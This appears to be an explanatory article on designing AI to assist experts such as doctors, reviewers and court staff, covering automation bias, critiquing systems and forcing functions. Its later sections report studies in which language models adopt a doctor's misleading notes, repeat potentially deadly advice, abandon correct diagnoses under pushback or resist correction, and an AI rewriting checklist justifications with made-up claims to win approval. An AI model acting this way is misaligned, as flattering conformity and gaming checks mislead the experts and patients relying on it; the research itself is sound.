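# Designing AI to assist human experts rather than replace them

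## What it means for AI to assist an expert, and how advice goes wrong

Decision support is the use of computer programs to help experts make judgments they remain responsible for, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a lawyer's reading of a contract or a pilot's response to a warning. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1970s. The newest ones use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, draft text and offer criticism in ordinary language. How much a program helps depends partly on its accuracy and partly on the role its designers give it. The program can give the expert an answer, check an answer the expert has already reached, lay out evidence, or make the decision without the expert.

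### One patient, four arrangements

A man sees his doctor after three weeks of fever and tiredness, and she hears a heart murmur that his earlier records do not mention. He may have a viral infection that is slow to clear and need only rest, or he may have endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves that can kill him. Doctors check for endocarditis with blood cultures, in which they try to grow bacteria from samples of the patient's blood.

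Suppose first that the AI answers before the doctor does. She types in the findings and gets a ranked list of diagnoses, with endocarditis at the top and blood cultures as the next step. This is the least work for her, and it appeals to people who think assistance should fit into the working day without extra effort, because busy experts abandon tools that slow them down. But an AI can be easy to use without answering first. For example, a warning that appears automatically also takes the doctor little effort.

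In another arrangement, the doctor decides first. After she records a viral infection and plans to see the patient again in a week, the AI points out that a viral infection does not account for the new murmur and that she has ordered no blood cultures. Advocates of this arrangement think AI serves experts best by catching omissions and helping them refine their own judgment. It grew out of critiquing systems, programs that comment on an expert's plan instead of first proposing their own.

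In another version, the AI supplies evidence but no recommendation. The doctor names the diagnoses she is considering, and the program lists the findings for and against each one. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) argued for a shift to this kind of support, called evaluative AI. He wrote that the designers of early decision support expected people to consider a recommendation and follow it when they should. Researchers instead found that people ignored recommendations they distrusted or followed recommendations blindly. An expert who receives only evidence has no recommendation to accept, so she must reason her way to an answer.

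Finally, the AI may decide alone. The program questions the man, orders the cultures and sends him to hospital, and the doctor sees him only if the program passes the case on. Supporters would let AI take over some decisions, or divide cases or steps between AI and experts (role separation). They point out that a person who overrules a more accurate program can make the result worse.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving doctors an AI's analysis before they made their own with giving it afterwards. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases with a version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources only, 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second. The three-point gap could be chance, since the trial could reliably detect only a ten-point difference. On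 the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the scores of doctors using it. These results count against the view that doctors must always commit to an answer first. They are a weaker test of AI as a critic, because both AI groups also received a table that compared their diagnoses with the AI's and criticised each one, so the trial varied the order but not the criticism.

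### Following wrong advice, and missing what the system did not flag

Whatever its role, the AI will sometimes be wrong, so the expert has to tell bad advice from good. Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. These terms describe how an expert responds to each piece of advice, not how much she trusts the program in general. If a program is right nine times in ten, a doctor who accepts every suggestion will usually do well, but she still over-relies on it when it is wrong.

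Everett and colleagues could observe how doctors relied on the AI in the group that answered first and then saw its view. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by two points or more in over half of them, and fell in 12, by a single point in all but one. The score did not change in 83 cases, some of which may reflect underreliance, since it would stay the same whether a doctor kept a right answer or a wrong one.

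Psychologists who studied pilots had met the overreliance problem much earlier and called it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition from that research, in which people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or a shortcut that replaces looking for themselves. In a commission error, the expert acts on wrong advice. For example, the AI puts a viral infection at the top of its list, and the doctor sends the man home although she heard the murmur herself. In an omission error, the expert fails to notice something because no warning appeared. For example, the AI does not flag missing tests, and the doctor does not realize that she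 hasn't ordered blood cultures.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flying task. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. For six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

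They did this knowing that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Thinking poorly of a program evidently does not stop people from relying on it. The aid still helped on balance, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, while students without it responded correctly to about 84.

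The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows the same pattern in medicine. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe from lists in which one drug was dangerous for the patient. Some scenarios had accurate computer alerts, some had none, and some had incorrect alerts that failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one.

| Share of scenarios with an error | No alerts | Accurate alerts | Wrong alerts |
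|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases changed the size of the bias, so overload does not explain it. The percentages are a poor guide to how often such errors happen on a ward, because the participants were students and the faulty alerts failed in every scenario that used them, a failure rate no hospital would tolerate for long. Qualified clinicians do make such errors, though. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,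 in a quarter of cases, with unnecessary drug treatment in 10%.

Showing people the evidence against wrong advice may not be enough to stop them from following it. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information that refuted it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing."

The risk of each error also differs across the four arrangements. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before the AI comments has some defence against commission errors, because she would have to change her mind to make one. She has no such defence against omission errors. If she gets used to an AI that points out what she forgot, she may start to take its silence as a sign that she has missed nothing. The problem is worst where the AI decides alone and she sees only the cases it refers to her, because nothing prompts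 her to check the others.

A second opinion can also go wrong by shifting towards the first. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently. But when they later examined a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, and in 3% of those where the AI had. The sample is small and the team did not plan the analysis in advance. If the effect is real, a doctor who goes first may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly reflects her own input.

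### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject advice from a program that they would accept from a person. For example, a radiologist who once saw a program mistake a fold of skin for a tumour might stop consulting it, even though she values the opinion of a colleague who makes such mistakes more often. People tend to forgive a program's errors less readily than a person's, and some worry that they alone will be blamed if they follow a program's advice and it turns out to be wrong. In some experiments, however, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation.

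Aversion is only one cause of underreliance. The medical students who prescribed a dangerous drug despite an accurate alert, in 8% of scenarios, may have distrusted the computer, misread the alert or disagreed with it. In the earlier trial that led to the one by Everett and colleagues, doctors using a language model did significantly worse than the model on its own. The earlier researchers suggested that the doctors lacked practice in writing instructions for the model, so they may never have received its good advice, rather than rejected it.

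The role an AI is given can itself lead people to reject its advice. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), a review of research on decisions made with language models, describes an experiment in which the AI helped people reason but withheld the answer. The added work led a disproportionate number of them to discard the advice entirely. This is a problem for evaluative AI, which requires the same kind of work.

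### From consultation programs to a choice of roles

The first medical expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from specialists, copied the way a senior consultant gives a verdict. The best known is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on severe infections. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology* describes MYCIN as working from about 500 rules. It asked the doctor a series of questions, then listed the bacteria that might be responsible in order of probability, with its confidence in each, its reasons and a recommended course of drugs. In a test, it chose antibiotics at least as well as human experts.

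No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a workshop report, attributes this to legal concerns and the half hour it took to enter the data. MYCIN's developers wrote in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, physicians would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a consultation could take up to an hour. Accuracy was not the obstacle for doctors. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians, who ranked the ability to explain advice above every other requirement and did not insist that a program never make a wrong diagnosis.

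A similar project at the University of Pittsburgh, INTERNIST-1, covered all of general internal medicine. Its co-developer Randolph Miller recalled in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010) that a single case took the user 60 to 90 minutes. He and his colleagues realized that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, and he gave up what he called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor supplies the facts and waits for a diagnosis. INTERNIST-1's successor, QMR, was a set of tools that gave results in seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter a few findings, such as fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses headed by endocarditis. She could also enter her own diagnosis and see which findings it explained and which expected findings were missing.

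Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that the early model's ambition had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. They were well placed to judge, but the early systems were also very slow. QMR changed both the program's role and its speed, so it is unclear from the history how much each had contributed.

Language models have removed the slowness, so the oracle is practical again. They have also made the AI's role easy to change. Everett and colleagues turned a general-purpose model into a collaborator by giving it written instructions, without retraining it. Across 113 papers, Chappidi and colleagues counted 17 roles that designers had given to language models. In 19 of the papers the model made a prediction and explained it, in four it gave a second opinion, and in just two it was told to support the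 user's reasoning without giving a decision.

By late 2026, the AI in any of these roles may well have more knowledge than the expert it assists. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison on primary-care cases, Anthropic's Opus model scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of diagnostic tests and 86.6 for initial treatment, while physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. The other four AI systems tested also outscored the physicians on both measures. At least on cases like these, a doctor reviewing such a system's advice is often judging a source more accurate than she is.

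## The case for AI that checks an expert's judgment and points out omissions

A doctor usually has more information about her patient than a program does, even when the program contains more medical knowledge than she has. She has examined him and heard him describe his symptoms, and she may remember that he stopped taking his tablets last month. Much of this never reaches the computer. Advocates of AI as a checker therefore want to leave the judgment to her and use the program for tasks people do badly. Experts forget routine steps, especially late in a long day, and they tend to stop looking once they find an explanation that fits, a habit doctors call premature closure. A program can go through its list as thoroughly for the fortieth patient as for the first.

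Advocates also argue that a reminder takes less work to check than an answer. If the AI tells the doctor that her patient has endocarditis, she has to work through the diagnosis again to know whether to believe it. If it tells her that she has ordered no blood cultures, she can confirm that by glancing at her orders, and then she only has to decide whether the patient needs them.

### What surgical checklists achieved

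The best-known evidence that experts benefit from reminders comes from the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items and involves no AI. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and at each pause someone reads out items for the others to confirm. These include the patient's identity, the part of the body to be operated on, any allergies, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and at the end whether the team has counted every sponge and instrument. Everyone already knows that these things matter, but they confirm them aloud because each person might otherwise assume a colleague had done them.

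In 2009, a study in eight countries compared patients who had surgery before and after hospitals adopted the surgical checklist. *Surgical checklists*, an article on the human factors involved, reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. Five years later, Urbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across Ontario, Canada, and found no significant fall in either. Their study was far larger. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that it covered roughly 109,000 patients before the checklist and 106,000 after, so a reduction in deaths anywhere near 47% would almost certainly have been detected.

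One likely explanation is that the two groups of hospitals used the list differently. A team can tick all 19 boxes without checking anything, and hospitals that volunteer for a study probably take more care than hospitals that adopt a list because they have to. The hospitals may also have had different room for improvement. Some hospitals in the 2009 study were in poor countries, where teams may have been skipping more of the steps, while Ontario's surgeons may already have been doing most of them. The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved in the same months.

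Smaller studies are inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one by Sewell and colleagues, who trained staff with a video and group sessions before introducing the checklist for orthopaedic operations in the UK. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but with 965 patients, neither change could be distinguished from chance. In a US study of 6,935 patients by Tillman and colleagues, deaths did not fall, but wound infections after bowel surgery dropped from 24.1% to 11.5%. This drop could be due to chance, since the team looked at infections in several kinds of surgery. It would also be expected if reminders help most where things often go wrong.

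An AI reminder works only if experts are omitting something important and will stop to deal with it. A paper checklist includes every item every time, even those the team has already done, which encourages people to rush through it. An AI that can read the expert's plan could point out only what is missing.

### How a critiquing system works

In a critiquing system, the expert first commits to a plan or an answer and enters it. The program then compares it with what its own knowledge would support and comments only where the two differ. If it finds no difference that matters, the expert carries on.

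ATTENDING, which Perry Miller developed at Yale in the early 1980s, checked anaesthetists' plans. The anaesthetist described the patient, the operation and the planned anaesthetic. The program worked through the risks of each part of the plan and wrote a few paragraphs in reply. For a patient with asthma, it might discuss the danger of provoking an attack and suggest another technique. Anaesthetists often disagree about the best approach, so it made sense to start from the doctor's preferred plan and check it for problems.

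Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues built and tested a critiquing system for blood banks. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff have to find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because the wrong donor blood can trigger a dangerous reaction. They test the patient's sample against a set of known cells and rule out antibodies one at a time. Guerlain's program let them do this on screen in their usual way. It interrupted when someone ruled out an antibody that the results did not exclude, skipped a standard test, or gave a final answer that did not fit the data. Staff made fewer wrong identifications with the program's criticism than without it. Because the program commented as they worked, they could correct a mistake before relying on it in later steps.

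These programs took a lot of work to extend, since someone had to write down the relevant knowledge for every new task. Language models have largely removed that obstacle because they can compare almost any written judgment with almost any written evidence. Clinics in Kenya have tried AI Consult, a checker based on a language model, with real patients, but some of the largest tests come from scientific publishing.

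### AI that checks papers and reviews

Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, must complete a 15-question checklist and justify each answer. The questions include whether they reported error bars and whether they disclosed enough for others to repeat the experiments. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that checked these answers before the deadline and showed the results only to the authors. For each question, GPT-4 received the full paper and the author's answer and justification, then looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and gave a score.

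Authors volunteered 234 submissions. In a survey afterwards, 70% of respondents said the assistant was useful, and the same share planned to change something. But only 63 people answered surveys both before and after using the tool, and the share who found it useful was about 20 points lower than the share who had expected it to be.

Their disappointment is understandable, because a critiquing system should comment only on differences that matter. This one flagged at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them. In one case, the authors answered that a question about mathematical proofs did not apply to their paper. The feedback confirmed this but still recommended that they state their statistical assumptions. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. Many of the inaccuracies were false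 alarms, where the feedback requested something the authors believed was already in the paper.

It is also unclear how much the papers improved, since the assistant seems to have improved the checklist justifications more than the research they described. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors put the same paper through the assistant twice, they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. When Goldberg and colleagues asked what people intended to change, the most common answer, from 14 authors, was the justifications themselves. Six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing.

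ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran a much stronger test. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the AI criticised the reviewers instead of the authors. The team randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews checked. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system compared it with the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. The reviewer received the comments privately and could ignore them.

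Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback prompted roughly one reviewer in six to make changes they would not otherwise have made. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. These pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the result shows that the advice was good when people took it. The team used a language model to compare the versions and estimated that reviewers adopted only 17.7% of all suggestions.

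The trial could not show whether the conference made better decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers that had at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real difference in acceptance rates would not have shown which papers deserved to be accepted. The trial measured whether reviews became clearer and more specific, which authors want, but a clear review can still be wrong.

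One of the team's own examples of success also shows how an AI's criticism can end up supplying the answer. A reviewer had complained that a paper applied its method only to image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and gave two sample questions, which the reviewer pasted into the review word for word. The questions may have been good, but it is hard to say the reviewer was refining their own judgment. An expert who has committed to an opinion can still accept an addition to it without much thought.

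Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. Respondents rated the feedback's usefulness at 4.24 on average on a seven-point scale, statistically no different from neutral. About 78% said they had meant to revise their reviews, and 57% said they did. The second figure is twice the revision rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted the more conscientious reviewers, and the average reviewer may have been less impressed.

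Several interviewees complained that the comments were generic or about wording, when the hard part of reviewing is judging the research. They would have preferred help finding earlier papers on the same idea. Others disliked being corrected after they thought they had finished. "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic," one said, adding that he would not go back to a review once it was written. More experienced reviewers were also less likely to revise. They may have had less to fix, but some interviewees thought senior colleagues would resent the advice.

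The critiquing approach asks experts to commit to a judgment before they hear any criticism, and the more firmly they have committed, the less they want to reopen the question. Guerlain's program partly avoided this problem by commenting while people were still working, whereas ICLR's comments arrived an hour after the reviewer had submitted the review.

### Checking debt cases in court

When someone who is sued does not respond, a court can rule for the other side without a trial. This is called a default judgment, and it is common in debt collection. In California, companies that buy old debts and sue for payment must first meet a list of legal requirements. For example, they must show that the debtor's last payment was recent enough for the claim to be within the time limit. Court staff may have only a few minutes to check a case file that averages 55 pages.

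In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court had ruled for a debt buyer. In 37 of them, the debt buyer should have had to correct errors before getting a judgment. In four, the amount should have been lower, and in another four, the court should not have granted judgment at all. Staff who know the law well were evidently missing the kinds of problems that a checker is meant to catch.

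The Stanford team built an assistant that examines seven requirements. For each one, it finds the relevant pages in the file and has a language model pick out the quotations and tables that bear on the question. It then searches the original documents for those passages and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. A reviewer can click through to the cited page.

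To test it, the team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes for each case. Students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate, a gain of 4.9 percentage points, and 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds on each requirement. They gained most when they had to search many pages for a fact, making 53% fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistance may help most in tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can find one, which supports the argument that easily checked advice is the most useful.

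The study provides weaker support for having the expert go first. The recommendations were on the screen while the students were deciding, so the AI answered first, with its answers structured as a checklist. The students without the assistant had the same checklist of requirements, which the researchers note may have raised their accuracy. The assistant's gains were therefore in addition to any improvement from the checklist itself.

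Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure for a tool meant to catch omissions, because most cases satisfied most of the requirements. A student can become more accurate by raising fewer false objections without catching more defects. The results for catching defects were mixed.

| Requirement | Defective cases | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 35 | 91% | 97% |
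| Debtor's address | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 19 | 58% | 95% |
| Balance of the debt | 17 | 82% | 76% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 56% | 56% |

The two declines amount to one or two cases each and may mean nothing. The rise from 58% to 95% is more substantial, and it matters to debtors because these errors can inflate what they have to pay. Court staff might also benefit more than the students did. The students were quite willing to reject cases even without help. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had serious defects.

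### Whether the expert should answer first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did worse on diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it first. But after seeing the analysis, they raised their scores on those parts by 14.9 points, and the number of cases with a perfect score rose from 61 to 88. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the case again, since no group of doctors reconsidered their answers without the AI.

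The group that answered first also did not always get the criticism it was supposed to get. In 10% of cases, the AI left out the table that compared their diagnoses with its own. Six of the 43 doctors did not follow the procedure in every case, and some pasted in only the case description, without the answers the AI was supposed to criticise. A more reliable system might have narrowed the gap. But doctors in the other group could skip the table, and even so, Everett and colleagues did not find that criticism beat a first opinion.

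A deeper reason the AI helped less when doctors went first may be its tendency to repeat the diagnoses they had given it. Many of the same researchers have since tested the extent of this tendency in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight language models, several of them at different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version diagnosed every case 20 times on its own, then did so again after seeing a doctor's notes and being told to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

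When the notes came from experts and included the correct diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the right answer, although a model could achieve that by copying. For the misleading notes, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the recommended next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The models then became 5.4 points less likely to list the right answer, and they also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, by 29.8 points. In at least one of its 20 attempts, it also repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had judged could cause a patient's death.

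An AI checker that adopts the expert's reasoning fails when the expert most needs it. If a doctor has overlooked endocarditis, the AI will probably overlook it too.

The problem is much worse in some models than in others. The misleading notes barely affected Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released more than a year after GPT-4o, and within the GPT-5 family, the versions that reasoned for longer were less easily misled than the version that did not reason. Simple precautions also helped. When the researchers introduced the notes with a sentence in which the doctor admitted she was unsure of her reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost, and the models still benefited from good notes. Running a case many times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in most of the runs cut the deadly ones from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful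 ones.

The obvious remedy is for the AI to form its judgment before it sees the expert's. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" approach for models that conform easily. The doctor can still commit to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer. She can record it where the program has no access to it while the program analyses the case separately, and the two answers are compared only afterwards. This keeps the AI from adopting her answer. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, because their doctors gave the AI the case and their answers together.

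Even if the doctor and the AI judge a case separately, they eventually have to compare their judgments, and Lopez and colleagues warn that the AI may give way at that point. In their tests, when GPT-4o had chosen the right diagnosis and a simulated doctor argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 switched in only 6% to 7% of such cases, but when they were wrong and the doctor was right, they accepted the correction only about a quarter of the time. Such resistance to correction would be a serious fault in an AI that had to reach a joint decision with the doctor. It matters less in a checker, because the doctor makes the decision and can overrule an objection she finds unconvincing. Giving way too easily is the worse fault in a checker, because the AI may drop an objection that the doctor should have considered.

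### Omissions that no list contains

A checklist covers only what someone thought to include. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) grouped the main criteria for judging papers in the guidelines of 13 conferences and journals into ten. They thought reviewers could judge only one of the ten fairly reliably from the manuscript, namely whether the paper reports everything it should. They considered soundness and reproducibility only partly checkable. For originality and importance, which often decide whether a paper is accepted, they argued that no reliable standard exists at the time of the decision.

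Designers of AI checkers have mostly been cautious about having them point out what an expert missed. Thakkar and colleagues built their system to improve the points a reviewer had already made, and chose not to have it suggest new ones. It could point out that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, but it rarely did, because the designers required certainty and an exact quotation as proof. These limits kept false alarms down, but they also meant that a reviewer who had missed a fatal flaw in an experiment would get advice on phrasing the other criticisms without being told about the flaw.

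Language models can suggest possibilities that a fixed checklist leaves out. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors had to give three possible diagnoses and three next steps, while the AI offered five diagnoses and seven next steps because the designers wanted to broaden the doctors' thinking. Such suggestions might counter premature closure, but they are harder to check than simple reminders. A doctor can confirm at a glance that she has ordered no blood cultures. If the AI tells her that she has not considered lymphoma, a cancer that can also cause weeks of fever and tiredness, she has to think about whether it fits, which takes as much work as judging any other diagnosis. The omissions that are easiest to verify tend to be the ones a good checklist would have caught. Checking the others takes an expert nearly as much work as evaluating answers proposed by an AI.

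### When the checker finds nothing

Experts also have to interpret a check that raises no objection, and systems often give them little information to help them do so. At ICLR, 2,692 of the reviews selected for checking received no comments because the AI judged that they needed none. Another 829 received none because the AI's draft comments failed the system's own quality tests. Reviewers saw the same result in both cases, so someone in the second group could easily have concluded that the AI approved of their review.

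Even explicit approval can be weak evidence that a paper has no gaps. Goldberg and colleagues made the NeurIPS assistant more lenient by having an AI rewrite the justifications, sometimes with made-up claims, without changing the research. Most authors have no reason to cheat on a private check, but the result shows that the assistant partly graded how well people described their work. An honest author who writes persuasively could therefore also get undeserved reassurance.

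A checker can reduce this risk by showing what it examined as well as what it found wrong. The court assistant reports whether each of its seven requirements is met and cites passages from the file, even for requirements it marks as met. A reviewer can therefore test its approvals as easily as its objections, and can see that it checked only those seven requirements. Reviewers may not use this evidence, however. The students could open all of it with a click, but they still missed a third of the cases in which the debtor's address was defective.

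## The case for AI that makes experts examine the reasoning

Some researchers want designers to build AI that makes experts think before they accept its advice, because experts may not read the evidence even when it is one click away. They argue that advice is safe only if the person who receives it thinks about the case herself. Careful thought takes effort, and people tend to avoid that effort when a plausible answer is already on the screen. On this view, most people will examine advice only if the design prompts them to.

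Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, drew on a theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, analytical kind. They argued that people decide whether to follow an AI's recommendations based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely analyse each one. Their remedy was to interrupt fast thinking long enough for slow thinking to start.

Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, agrees that people accept advice too easily but does not blame intuition. Experienced people often reach good answers quickly, and he cites a study in which doctors diagnosed stomach and bowel complaints better by intuition than by working through hypotheses step by step. He would let experts keep their hunches and give them what they need to test those hunches.

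### Why an explanation is often not enough

In many experiments, explanations of an AI's reasoning left people's overreliance on the AI unchanged or even increased it, perhaps because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. These results contradict the hope around which the field of explainable AI grew up, that people who could see faulty reasoning would reject the conclusion.

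In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested instead that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so it made sense to skip it. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal could check an AI's list of calories for each ingredient only by estimating and adding up the calories herself.

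They tested this account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

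The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because tracing a route was much easier than finding one. When the researchers instead wrote the route as a list of directions, which participants had to match to the maze step by step, people followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.

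Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. People can evidently reject bad advice if the mistake is easy to see or they have a reason to look for it.

This fits the result from the Californian debt cases, where AI assistance helped law students most when they could check a fact faster than they could find it. But mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations, because a wrong explanation always contained a visible error. A language model that wrongly diagnoses a viral infection can write a fluent explanation without an error as obvious as a line through a maze wall. To find the flaw, the doctor has to go back over the patient's symptoms, which is the work the AI was meant to save her.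 If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, explanations like this will do little to reduce overreliance, however well written they are.

### Interrupting quick acceptance

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about an answer before they accept it. Medicine used such steps before AI designers did. For example, a hospital might ask doctors to pause before settling on a diagnosis, or to explicitly rule out one alternative.

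Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions for AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, then picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap and explained its suggestion. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate 75% of the time. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

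| Share of meals where participants chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI helped overall, but when it was wrong, it caused many people to miss an answer they would have found alone. Forcing functions prevented some of these errors. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants who were immediately shown its advice and explanation followed the advice in 64% of cases, compared with 48% for participants who had a forcing function. The three forcing functions were about equally effective.

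Overall accuracy hardly changed, however, which suggests that people who met a forcing function also rejected more of the good advice. Whether forcing functions are worth using therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If following bad advice could lead a doctor to send home a patient with endocarditis, while rejecting good advice leads to one unnecessary blood test, a forcing function could be worth using even if the doctor makes just as many mistakes. If both mistakes are equally serious, this experiment gives no reason to slow the doctor down.

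An AI can also prompt thought by asking a question. Instead of telling the doctor that a viral infection does not account for her patient's murmur, it could ask her whether it does. With no statement to accept, she has to work out an answer herself. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people made better judgements when the AI phrased its assessments as questions than when it explained them or gave no feedback. But a leading question can still push people towards a wrong answer, and an expert who has to answer 40 questions a day may stop thinking about them.

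Highlighting requires less effort from the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, where business researchers used a tool that marked possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. The marking made their work more accurate without significantly increasing the time it took. The tool withholds nothing and shows people where to look, which makes checking easier, as in the large mazes. But people may treat unmarked text as safe, much as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did with drugs the computer failed to flag.

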